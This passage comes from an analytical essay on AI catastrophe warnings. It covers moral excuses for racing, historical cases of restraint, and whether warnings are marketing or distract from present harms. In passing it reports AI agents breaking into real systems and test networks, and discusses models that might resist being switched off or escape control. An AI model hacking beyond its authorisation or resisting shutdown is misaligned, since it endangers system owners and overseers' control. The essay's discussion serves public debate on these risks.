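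Another mistake is to treat a small share of a harm as no harm. Glover imagined 100 bandits raiding a village where 100 people each have a plate of 100 beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every plate. Nobody would miss the bean that any one bandit took, but together the bandits take everyone's lunch. Glover thought each bandit was responsible for a hundredth of the harm, which equals one whole lunch. AI companies could do something similar if each cut its testing by a few days because the others had.

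A student in Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019), an earlier version of the notes, objects that one person's share of a harm may be too small to make the act wrong, as with one resident's contribution to the smog in Los Angeles. The objection is reasonable when applied to millions of residents, but much less so when applied to half a dozen frontier AI companies.

Glover also discussed spirals, in which one person's action changes what others do. If supporters of a losing party don't vote because a single vote seems pointless, the party looks weaker and loses more supporters. In 2025, OpenAI decided that it could relax its safeguards in response to a rival's risky release. That could start a spiral, because one careless release could lead to another.

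Other philosophers doubt that making no difference is a sufficient excuse. In 1973 Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If George refuses, someone keener will get the job. The argument for a safety-minded AI company is similar. Williams objected that utilitarians, who judge actions only by their consequences, would tell George to take the job without giving proper weight to his integrity. Glover also judged such cases by their consequences, so he and Williams disagreed about the basic standard for judging them.

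Derek Parfit's objection in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) is harder for the companies to answer. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference by itself. Without this principle, if six AI companies jointly caused a disaster, each could escape blame by saying that the other five would have caused it anyway.

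Glover saw a danger in letting people freely use the excuse that their actions make no difference, because they would falsely claim this to justify terrible behaviour. Executives whose companies are worth hundreds of billions of dollars have an unusually strong incentive to believe such false claims.

"Better us than someone careless" is a stronger argument, but a company that makes it takes on more responsibility, because it has promised to do better than its replacement and outsiders can ask whether it has. Amodei seems to accept this, writing that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it". If they do, the makers can't blame a bad result on inevitable technological progress.

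### Technologies that governments slowed

Governments have slowed technologies before, including some that their rivals wanted. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but today only nine do. Treaties, American military protection and the difficulty of enriching uranium all helped. Advanced AI chips are a similar bottleneck, since few companies can make them and large data centres are hard to hide. But limits on chips would become less effective over time, because AI developers need less computation each year to reach the same ability, while the uranium needed for a bomb doesn't fall each year in the same way.

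Biologists slowed their own research in 1974, when leading scientists called for a pause on some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California the following year, and in 1976 the American government issued safety guidelines for the work it funded. Most of the research then went ahead, and the biotechnology industry developed afterwards. The case suggests that a short pause need not stop a field from growing. This pause was easier to arrange, though, because most of the scientists depended on public grants and few companies had money at stake.

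China has also restricted its own researchers. In 2018 He Jiankui announced the birth of the first babies from gene-edited embryos, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. His case fits the excuse that someone else will do it anyway, but there was no rush to follow him. Gene-edited babies, however, offered China far less money and military power than AI does.

Biological weapons are a more worrying precedent. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them and then secretly ran an enormous programme for years. The treaty had no provision for inspections. Anyone who fears that China would cheat on an AI agreement can reasonably cite this case, although it is also a reason to include inspections.

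Encryption software is probably closest to AI in how easily people can copy it. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, but programs spread over the internet anyway, and the government relaxed most of the rules in 2000. A government would have just as much trouble recalling an AI model once its weights were public. Training a new frontier model is different, because it still takes many chips, a lot of electricity and months of work.

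None of these technologies was at once as profitable, as useful to militaries and as easy to copy as AI, and people looking for examples of restraint tend to pick the successes. The history is weak evidence that governments could stop AI permanently, but good evidence that they could delay the next generation of models, particularly if the United States and China agreed to.

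## Are warnings of catastrophe a sales pitch?

An executive who calls AI unstoppable makes it sound like a good investment. Many critics think that calling it potentially deadly also attracts money, though this seems a much stranger way to do it.

### From danger to value

The critics reason that a system powerful enough to kill everyone must also be able to do valuable work, so warnings of extinction would make customers keener to buy AI and investors keener to pay for the next model. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, the media scholar Serazio (2026) remarked that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely deal with your work emails. Serazio grants that the danger may be real, but thinks the warnings help sell AI whether or not the speakers intend it.

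Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the word "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Someone who warns that chatbots will soon decide how everyone votes, for example, has accepted the sellers' claims about how persuasive chatbots are. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), applied the idea to Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, and to Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there. Hubinger had put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. Seymour doesn't doubt that both men are sincere.

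The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that if warnings make AI sound powerful, they also make it sound valuable. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks may burst into flames and that it can't do anything about this while less cautious carmakers exist. Newport wanted to show how absurd the AI companies sound, but the example also suggests that their warnings might not sell anything, since a risk of fire is a defect and doesn't make buyers think better of a truck.

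Some AI warnings do advertise a useful skill. A model that can break into a bank's computers can probably also find the security flaws the bank needs to fix. But if a model might escape its developer's control, the bank has a good reason to keep it away from the accounts. Coxon and Hubinger were warning mainly about loss of control, which is more likely to put customers off, though a reader who remembers only that AI is frighteningly clever may still be impressed.

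Investors who believe AI companies will profit from replacing workers may not need warnings of extinction to persuade them to invest. The writer Cory Doctorow, whom Willison (2025) quotes, says AI companies promise investors that AI will do people's jobs and that employers will pay the companies half of the wages they save.

### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs. It withheld the full version because people might use it for fake news, spam or abuse, and released larger and larger versions over the next nine months. In August two researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the full model. When OpenAI released its own full version in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

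The warning was wrong about GPT-2, or at least several years early. But in May 2024 OpenAI reported stopping five covert influence campaigns that had used its models, although none seemed to have gained much of an audience that way. OpenAI had no product to sell when it announced GPT-2, but it set up a profit-making arm the following month, and Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion that July. The publicity may have helped, though Microsoft had plenty of other reasons to be interested.

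In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected security researchers and companies access to its Claude Mythos Preview model, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Capitalist Unrealism* (Katch, 2026) includes a description of the launch as the height of "doom marketing", in which companies attract investors and journalists with harrowing claims about their own products. Willison, an independent programmer, thought the restriction sounded necessary.

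This time outside tests supported the warning. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to beat a small, weakly defended network the institute had built for testing. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated network in every completed run. The models had their safeguards turned off and were accidentally given some extra access, and nobody was defending the network. But OpenAI's agents had also broken into real systems over the summer, without such help from a test designer.

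Anthropic's warning was therefore largely right. It was also good advertising, because companies pay for software that finds their security flaws. But keeping the model from most customers must have cost Anthropic some sales. A company interested only in revenue could have advertised the same skill and sold the model to everyone.

### Alexander's reply

The psychiatrist and blogger Alexander (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the marketing story is plainly false, as are the related claims that the warnings distract from present harms or help big companies capture regulation. He says that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that executives gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be very stupid.

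Alexander's best-known outside experts are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. Both began campaigning about the danger in 2023. LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, isn't worried. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives their estimates of the chance of disaster as 10–20% for Hinton, 20% for Bengio and less than 0.01% for LeCun, compared with 10–25% for Dario Amodei of Anthropic. If the warnings were marketing, LeCun should be more alarmed than Hinton and Bengio, because he has a company to promote.

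Hinton is less independent than Alexander suggests, since he had worked at Google for ten years. But he left to speak freely, and he no longer had an employer to promote when he gave his warnings.

Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, replies that the AI industry imposed the extinction story on everyone else and now seems to believe its own myth. This would explain why the speakers are sincere. It fits less well with the age of the story, which the industry may have made much more famous but didn't invent. Ball himself mentions the physicist Stephen Hawking and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who were giving such warnings by 2014 and had no AI to sell. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage.

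### What AI researchers think

Alexander's broadest evidence is a 2024 survey that AI Impacts describes in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It covered people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Alexander reports that over half saw at least a 10% risk of AI leading to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. He adds that most were academics without a company affiliation, and that 72% wanted AI safety research to have higher priority.

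The wording covers more than extinction, because people could survive and still lose all control over their future. AI Impacts asks the question in three versions and gives each to a random share of the researchers. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the 2023 versions were about future AI advances in general, people's inability to control AI, and AI advances within the next 100 years. Depending on the version, between 41.2% and 51.4% of researchers gave such an outcome more than a 10% chance.

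The cut-off matters too, because people like round numbers. "At least 10%" includes everyone who answered exactly 10%, while "more than 10%" leaves them out. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median in 2023 was 5% for two versions of the question and 10% for the other. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) gives an average of 16.2% for one version, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%. The answers vary too widely for any of these numbers to be quoted as the experts' estimate.

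Low response rates could also distort the result. The 2024 survey used much the same method as the 2023 one, for which AI Impacts sent 20,066 emails. Of these, 1,607 bounced. A total of 2,778 people answered, a response rate of 15% once the bounced emails are excluded. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the survey would exaggerate how common the worry is.

If worried researchers were three times as likely as others to answer a survey, 25 worried researchers would send as many replies as 75 others, and a worry shared by a quarter of the field would look as if half shared it. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in 2021, applied the same assumption to the 2023 figures in a discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, which cut the worried share from about 40% to about 20%. He thought a threefold bias was implausibly large, and even 20% would be a lot of people.

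AI Impacts had tried to avoid this bias by paying people to answer and describing the subject in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered any questions, 95% reached the end, so few people can have quit over the extinction questions. Researchers who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines had the same median as everyone else, 5%, and campaigners can't have produced that result. Researchers in industry and in academia both had medians of at least 5%, which fits Alexander's claim that the worry isn't limited to companies, although it doesn't show that the two groups are equally worried.

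Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the surveys partly for their links to effective altruism, a movement that ranks AI among the gravest threats to humanity. Those links are a good reason to examine the surveys' questions and sampling, but both are fairly sound.

A more serious problem is that these researchers may not know much about the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. An expert at training image classifiers may be no better than a well-read outsider at predicting whether AI will cause a catastrophe. The surveys are good evidence that many people with nothing to sell are worried, but not of how worried they should be.

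Researchers' opinions on policy support the same conclusion. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

### Amodei before Anthropic

Amodei's history supports Alexander's second reason. On 27 October 2013, he took part in a long discussion of strategy at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had been warning about superintelligence for years. OpenAI didn't exist yet, and Amodei wasn't working in technology. The record of the discussion runs to 62 pages. Spending that long on the subject suggests an unusual interest in the danger, but it doesn't show that he rated the danger then as he does now.

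In July 2017 Amodei, then an employee of OpenAI, said on the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he mainly worked on safety. He hoped that the growing number of AI developers could cooperate, and feared an arms race in which they neglected safety. His 2026 call for a slower pace rests on the same fear.

Alexander also cites a *New Yorker* account of how the subject was received inside OpenAI. In 2017, Page Hedley, a lawyer whom Amodei had hired, told executives how a coalition of laboratories might avoid a catastrophic race. As Hedley remembers it, Greg Brockman kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. If he remembers correctly, Brockman, OpenAI's most commercially minded leader, did not see safety as a way to make money.

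The 2017 statements are weaker evidence than the 2013 discussion, because OpenAI was already raising money on the promise of building AI safely. Amodei's past is also not evidence about anyone else. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Musk and other donors with similar fears then helped fund OpenAI. So warnings of catastrophe once helped start an AI company, even if everyone involved believed them.

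By November 2023, when ChatGPT was a huge success, Altman was saying he didn't think we would all go extinct. A cynic can say that Altman used the fear while he needed donors and dropped it when he had customers. That may be unfair, but if it's true, he can't have thought fear was good for selling chatbots.

### People who left

Resigning usually costs money, which makes it better evidence of sincerity than a speech. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on its exit agreements, but Kokotajlo couldn't have counted on that at the time.

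Coxon's sacrifice is harder to measure. Alexander thinks leaving Anthropic probably cost him millions of dollars in equity. But Axios reported that he had been there only four months, and Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, put it at about six weeks, or a few months at most. Technology companies usually hand over shares gradually over several years, often with none in the first year. So Coxon probably gave up the chance to earn Anthropic shares more than shares he already owned. That chance was still worth a great deal, since he left two months before the company's stock market listing. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, expected him to find another well-paid job in AI safety almost immediately.

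In a thread that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, Coxon wrote that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt" and that many executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press. Someone using fear as marketing would sound more frightened in public than in private. This is only one man's account of private conversations, but other insiders were also worried. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called it "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

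Someone who gives up shares by resigning shows that their belief is sincere, but people have given up far more for beliefs that turned out to be false.

### Did the warnings pay?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was on the stock market in September 2026, so nobody can check how that month's warnings affected their share prices. Anthropic listed on 19 November, sold about $81 billion of shares and closed its first day up 17%, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Investors bought the shares despite the warning of existential risk in the prospectus, which securities law had probably obliged Anthropic to include. In May, *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* (2026) had already complained that companies like Anthropic keep warning of disaster and then taking in tens of billions of dollars.

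But investors had a more ordinary reason to want the shares. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to *Fortune*'s *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). A company growing that fast could probably have raised the money without warning of catastrophe.

The sales figures also don't show a rush of customers after Coxon's post. Quarter-on-quarter revenue growth fell from about 144% to about 47% in the quarter of the post. This doesn't prove that fear put customers off, since only the last three weeks of the quarter came after the post and few companies can keep growing by 144% every three months.

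Fear doesn't seem to stop people from using AI. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 Americans in which 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, yet 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that in another poll, taken after Coxon's post, about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The polls used different questions, so comparing them doesn't show whether the post changed anyone's mind. Neither poll shows that people use chatbots because they think AI is dangerous.

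The warnings hurt the AI industry politically. Axios counted 142 million views of Coxon's warning on X. Within two days, Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, described a "blind race to build a death machine first". Ted Cruz, the Republican senator who had wanted America to outrace China, called the risks frightening and said that AI needed guardrails.

An example shows how large the marketing benefit would have to be. Suppose an AI company is worth 100 under light regulation and 60 under strict regulation, and strict regulation has a 20% chance of passing. The company's expected value is 92. If public warnings raise that chance to 50%, its expected value falls to 80. The warnings would have to make the company 15% more valuable under either kind of regulation to bring its expected value back to 92. This supports Alexander's view that the plot would be foolish, unless strict regulation hurt the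 company's rivals more.

Companies that sell AI also don't usually advertise it with fear. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and more power for entrepreneurs.

Nvidia would profit from spreading fear if fear sold AI in general, since its chips run so much of the industry. But its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the *New Yorker* in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology, and compared it to a microwave oven. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fears of an AI takeover were more hysterical than valid. In 2014, according to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg had tried to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook were endangering the world.

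The sales argument may still hold for a company that can present itself as the careful one, because warnings could attract recruits and cautious customers such as hospitals. Anthropic could gain this way, while Nvidia could not, because it sells chips to careful and careless developers alike. But Anthropic would need people who fear AI to trust the company with it, and by November many of them no longer did.

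### Sincere, profitable or true

A company that sells burglar alarms may warn of rising burglaries because its staff are worried, and the warning may also sell alarms. Neither fact shows whether burglaries are rising, so someone would have to check with the police. Arguments about AI often skip that step, with critics assuming a warning is false because it is profitable and defenders assuming it is true because it is sincere.

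| Warning | Did the speaker mean it? | Did it help the business? | Was it right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on GPT-2, 2019 | Probably | Possibly, through publicity | Not about that model |
| Anthropic on Mythos Preview, 2026 | Probably | Probably, though it limited sales | Largely |
| Coxon on extinction, 2026 | Almost certainly | No sign of it | Unsettled |

Seymour argues that the extinction warnings are false as well as convenient. He thinks a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, so it can't develop a dangerous goal and scheme to protect it. In his view, researchers who say that a model "wants" to stay switched on are mistaking a useful description of its behaviour for a cause. That mistake is common, but it supports his conclusion less than he thinks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did the same damage whether or not they had goals in his sense, and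 a more capable system could do worse.

Critics of the industry don't have to agree with him. *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), published in the same magazine that month, accepts that AI poses major threats and argues that managing them will require challenging the industry's concentrated power.

Karpf's view differs from both. He thinks the people giving the warnings believe them, and that the marketing hype is a by-product. But he traces their belief to the Rationalists, an online movement devoted to clearer thinking. He likens the movement to a cult and says nearly everyone in AI safety belongs to it. This explanation can't account for the researchers who had barely thought about the subject and still gave a median estimate of 5%.

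Karpf's practical conclusion doesn't depend on that explanation. He says each of these executives believes that humanity's fate depends on his own company building superintelligence first, so each will drop any promise that gets in the way. On this view, an executive's sincerity doesn't make his promises more reliable, because someone who thinks he is saving the world can justify breaking almost any commitment. Anthropic's reasons for giving up its promise to pause fit this argument well.

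Many people who do fear extinction have reached a similar conclusion about Anthropic. In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which called for treating the danger as a global priority. On 18 November 2026 the Center published the statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. It had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to the Center's *AISN #86* (2026).

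The signers didn't all agree about the danger. They included the physicist Max Tegmark, who has campaigned about it for years, the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long doubted it, and some people who want AI to develop faster. They could still sign the same statement, because companies have no good excuse for racing if they believe their own warnings, and shouldn't be giving those warnings if they don't. Anthropic answers that someone careful has to be at the front. The shares still rose when they went on sale the next day.

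## Do the warnings draw attention away from present harms?

In February 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after face-recognition software wrongly identified her as a suspect. Many critics of the AI industry think talk of extinction makes cases like hers easier to ignore. That could be true even if the people giving the warnings are sincere and right.

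These critics point to harms that are already happening, including mortgage software that discriminates against black applicants, surveillance by police and employers, poor conditions for the workers who label training data, and fraud using cloned voices. They also object to companies copying writers' and artists' work to train models, and to the electricity that data centres use.

### Who might be distracted

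The claim could be about several groups of people, and evidence about one group says little about the others.

| Who might be distracted | What would show it |
|---|---|
| The public | People worry less about present harms after hearing about extinction |
| Journalists | They write less about present harms when extinction is in the news |
| Researchers and funders | They put less work or money into present harms |
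| Lawmakers and officials | They spend less time on present harms, or pass fewer laws on them |

In each case the comparison is with what would have happened without the warnings, which nobody can observe directly. A fall in the share of attention given to present harms doesn't show that they get less attention than before. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 articles on AI harms one year, all about present ones, and 300 the next year, of which 100 are about extinction. The share on present harms has fallen from 100% to 67%, but the number of articles about them has doubled from 100 to 200.

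### The critics' case

A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* is the best-known version of the argument. In passages that the AI Now Institute republished, the editors argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to develop AI, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation, and that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. They concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", a line quoted in a later reply, *Big bang, low bar*.

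Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out this argument premise by premise and found most of it unsupported. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they saw no evidence that the warnings caused this. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the alarm. They added that executives are prominent in policy debates in many industries, including ones that play down their risks. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, so the paper isn't from a neutral party, but its point about cause and effect is sound.

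Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making, thinks AI companies are distracting people on purpose. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compared them with the tobacco companies of the 1950s, which answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. AI companies instead point to a much greater future danger, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the companies can control what they have built.

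Kayser-Bril's main evidence is timing. In March and May 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, executives signed open letters about the danger of AI. In a speech that September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the second letter's warning about extinction, and moments later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had accepted.

The essay is less convincing about what happened next. Kayser-Bril says von der Leyen was pushing to water down the AI Act a few months later, but the Commission did not propose delaying the Act's duties on high-risk systems until November 2025, more than two years after the speech. In between, the EU passed the Act with its duties on hiring software intact and with bans on practices such as social scoring, so if executives meant to distract the negotiators from present harms, they mostly failed.

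The technology journalist Karl Bode is more worried about the state of American regulators. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026), he complained that coverage of Jacob Coxon's resignation hardly mentioned corruption or deregulation. Ten days later, in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, he argued that regulators no longer function and that doomsday talk distracts the public from this. He noted that the Trump administration had dismissed officials responsible for cybersecurity preparedness, and predicted that no AI regulation in the public interest would pass.

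By early December Congress had passed none of its main bills on frontier AI, so the prediction has held up so far at the federal level. But a regulator that can't function can't deal with either fraud or runaway AI agents, so the weakness of regulators is at least as much a reason to take the warnings seriously as to ignore them. Futrelle (2026) drew that conclusion in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in *The Nation*, a left-wing magazine that is hardly friendly to the industry. He advised being afraid and regulating aggressively. Bode didn't count articles, so his complaint about the press is an impression, though it may well be right.

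### Do the warnings deserve the attention?

Academics have made a related complaint about research on AI and existential risk. For *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large databases of academic journals for such research in September 2024. They found 233 items, removed duplicates and papers that weren't mainly about the subject, and analysed the remaining 81. At least two of the three researchers read each one.

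Bareis and colleagues thought much of this literature was poor. Many papers treated AI as a person competing with humans, or assumed that machines would become conscious. Authors often calculated the probability or date of a catastrophe, which made speculation look precise. Almost none discussed the chips, money and politics that any future AI would depend on. Bareis and colleagues also argued that, because politicians and the public have limited attention, resources spent on one possible future must come from another or from a present problem.

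The review is useful evidence about the papers, but it didn't measure anyone's attention. Its last step also assumes, without proof, that worry about catastrophe displaces worry about present harms from AI. A new worry about AI might instead take time from tax policy or football and leave attention to AI discrimination unchanged. The selection of papers also matters because much of the technical work on AI safety appears at conferences or online without going through a journal. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses some scientific views.

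Their account of American politics is also partly wrong. They say that ties between the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance helped move existential risk to the centre of policymaking. But Andreessen has spent millions of dollars on candidates who favour light regulation, and Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety.

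Disagreements about whether the warnings distract from present harms often come from disagreements about the size of the danger. Someone who thinks AI has almost no chance of causing extinction will consider any hearing on the subject a waste, while someone who puts the chance at 10% will think legislators spend far too little time on it. Counting hearings can show whether one subject has displaced the other, but it can't settle how large the danger is.

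### What people worry about

Researchers have tested the claim with experiments in only one of the four areas, public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part in more than one. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

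Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers took the headlines from real news stories and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers.

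Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the study, they judged whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how much impact it would have. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed some of these ratings.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
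| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

The headlines therefore made people somewhat more worried about existential risk but did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harms. In the third study, participants thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of both about the same.

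The drop of 0.42 in the second study is the best evidence for distraction. Hoes and Gilardi tested many predictions, so they adjusted their results for the chance that some would look significant by luck. After the adjustment, the drop narrowly missed the usual cut-off for significance (the p-value was 0.051, and the cut-off is 0.05). There was no drop in the third study, which was larger. It wasn't an exact repeat, though, because half of the people in the second study were British and everyone in the third was American.

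The experiments have limits that matter for the wider claim. People read five headlines once and answered questions straight away, which is very different from seeing weeks of front-page coverage. By 2024 many of them, including people in the control group, had probably already heard that AI might kill everyone. They also rated each risk separately and could give both a high score, whereas a committee with time for one hearing has to choose. Hoes made a modest claim when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to funding and institutions' agendas.

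Some people who want the public to care more about AI policy have found talk of extinction ineffective. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that it hadn't produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death, and that worry rises when messages mention nearer problems such as lost jobs or harm to mental health. If so, talk of extinction is unlikely to draw much public attention away from nearer problems. They were writing ten months before Coxon's post, which reached far more people than most campaigns. But even after that post, American voters evidently still cared about electricity, and they rejected data centres in almost every ballot measure on them in November 2026.

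### News coverage

Extinction got only a small part of the news coverage of AI harms in the years after ChatGPT's release. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to sort the harms mentioned in English-language news articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the 16,312 articles that described a harm, 7.2% mentioned existential risks, compared with about 25% for economic risks such as job losses, 13.6% for privacy and 13% for discrimination. An article could fall into more than one category.

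Environmental harm appeared in only 1.9% of the articles, which supports the criticism that the press neglected energy use in this period. But economic risks received more than three times as much coverage as existential ones, so if any topic displaced the environment, it was more likely jobs than extinction.

The figures are rough. The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, largely because of paywalls. Of the 1,060 descriptions of harms that two of the researchers sorted by hand, the language model put about 15% in a clearly wrong category.

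The categories can also mislead. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, examined 12,385 articles from six countries over the same period. It found that right-wing American outlets mentioned discrimination or toxic content in 36% of their articles about AI harms, compared with 25% for left-wing outlets. But the right-wing outlets were often complaining about AI systems biased against conservatives, or about Google's image generator showing America's founders as people of colour, so someone who read only that coverage might never hear about mortgage software.

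Neither study shows how coverage changed from month to month. The average could be 7% over almost three years even if, for a few weeks in the spring of 2023, extinction filled the front pages and other stories about AI disappeared. Both studies also end two years before Coxon resigned. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for the autumn of 2026, so the claim that extinction crowded out other AI stories then is untested. It is more plausible for those weeks than for the earlier period.

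### Research and money

AI researchers still study discrimination. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences for words related to different harms. The number of papers on AI safety, which they define broadly to include bias, rose from about 600 in 2022 to more than 2,000 in 2025. False information and discrimination were the main topics throughout, well ahead of malicious use and harmful content.

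They also read the technical documents that seven large developers published with their models. The documents covered discrimination and hate speech from the beginning. Hacking and weapons got more attention in the last two years of the period, as one would expect if catastrophe warnings were influencing the companies, but the companies added these topics without dropping the earlier ones.

Chalkidis and Søgaard looked for a different kind of neglect and found that only ten of about 18,000 conference papers in 2025 dealt with the effects of AI on people's thinking or mental health, such as losing skills or becoming addicted to a chatbot. They suggest several reasons, none of which has much to do with extinction: the law doesn't require companies to deal with these harms, the harms are hard to measure, and companies have little incentive to tell people to use their products less. The study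 didn't count papers on loss of control, energy use or working conditions, so it can't show whether extinction research grew at the expense of research on present harms.

There is less data on funding. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after the open letters, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. That November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects on society. These increases are the opposite of what we would expect if the warnings drew money away from present harms, but foundations often plan grants long in advance, and a few grants may not represent the whole field. There doesn't seem to be a reliable count of annual spending on each kind of harm, so nobody can say how much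 money would have gone to present harms without the warnings.

### Lawmakers' time

Nobody seems to have counted American bills or hearings by type of harm since 2022. The available evidence mostly shows policymakers dealing with both present harms and catastrophic risks. Swoboda and colleagues note that President Biden's 2023 order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as dangerous models. In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risk, while signing bills on deepfakes and other current problems. One of his objections was that SB 1047 overlooked harm from smaller models, so concern about more ordinary uses of AI helped defeat the bill.

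State legislatures have also been far more active on present harms than on catastrophic risk. The hundreds of state bills that OpenAI complained about in early 2025 covered subjects from hiring to deepfakes, whereas only three states have passed a frontier safety law. The comparison is crude because bills can be trivial and most fail, but it would look very different if fear of extinction had dominated state politics.

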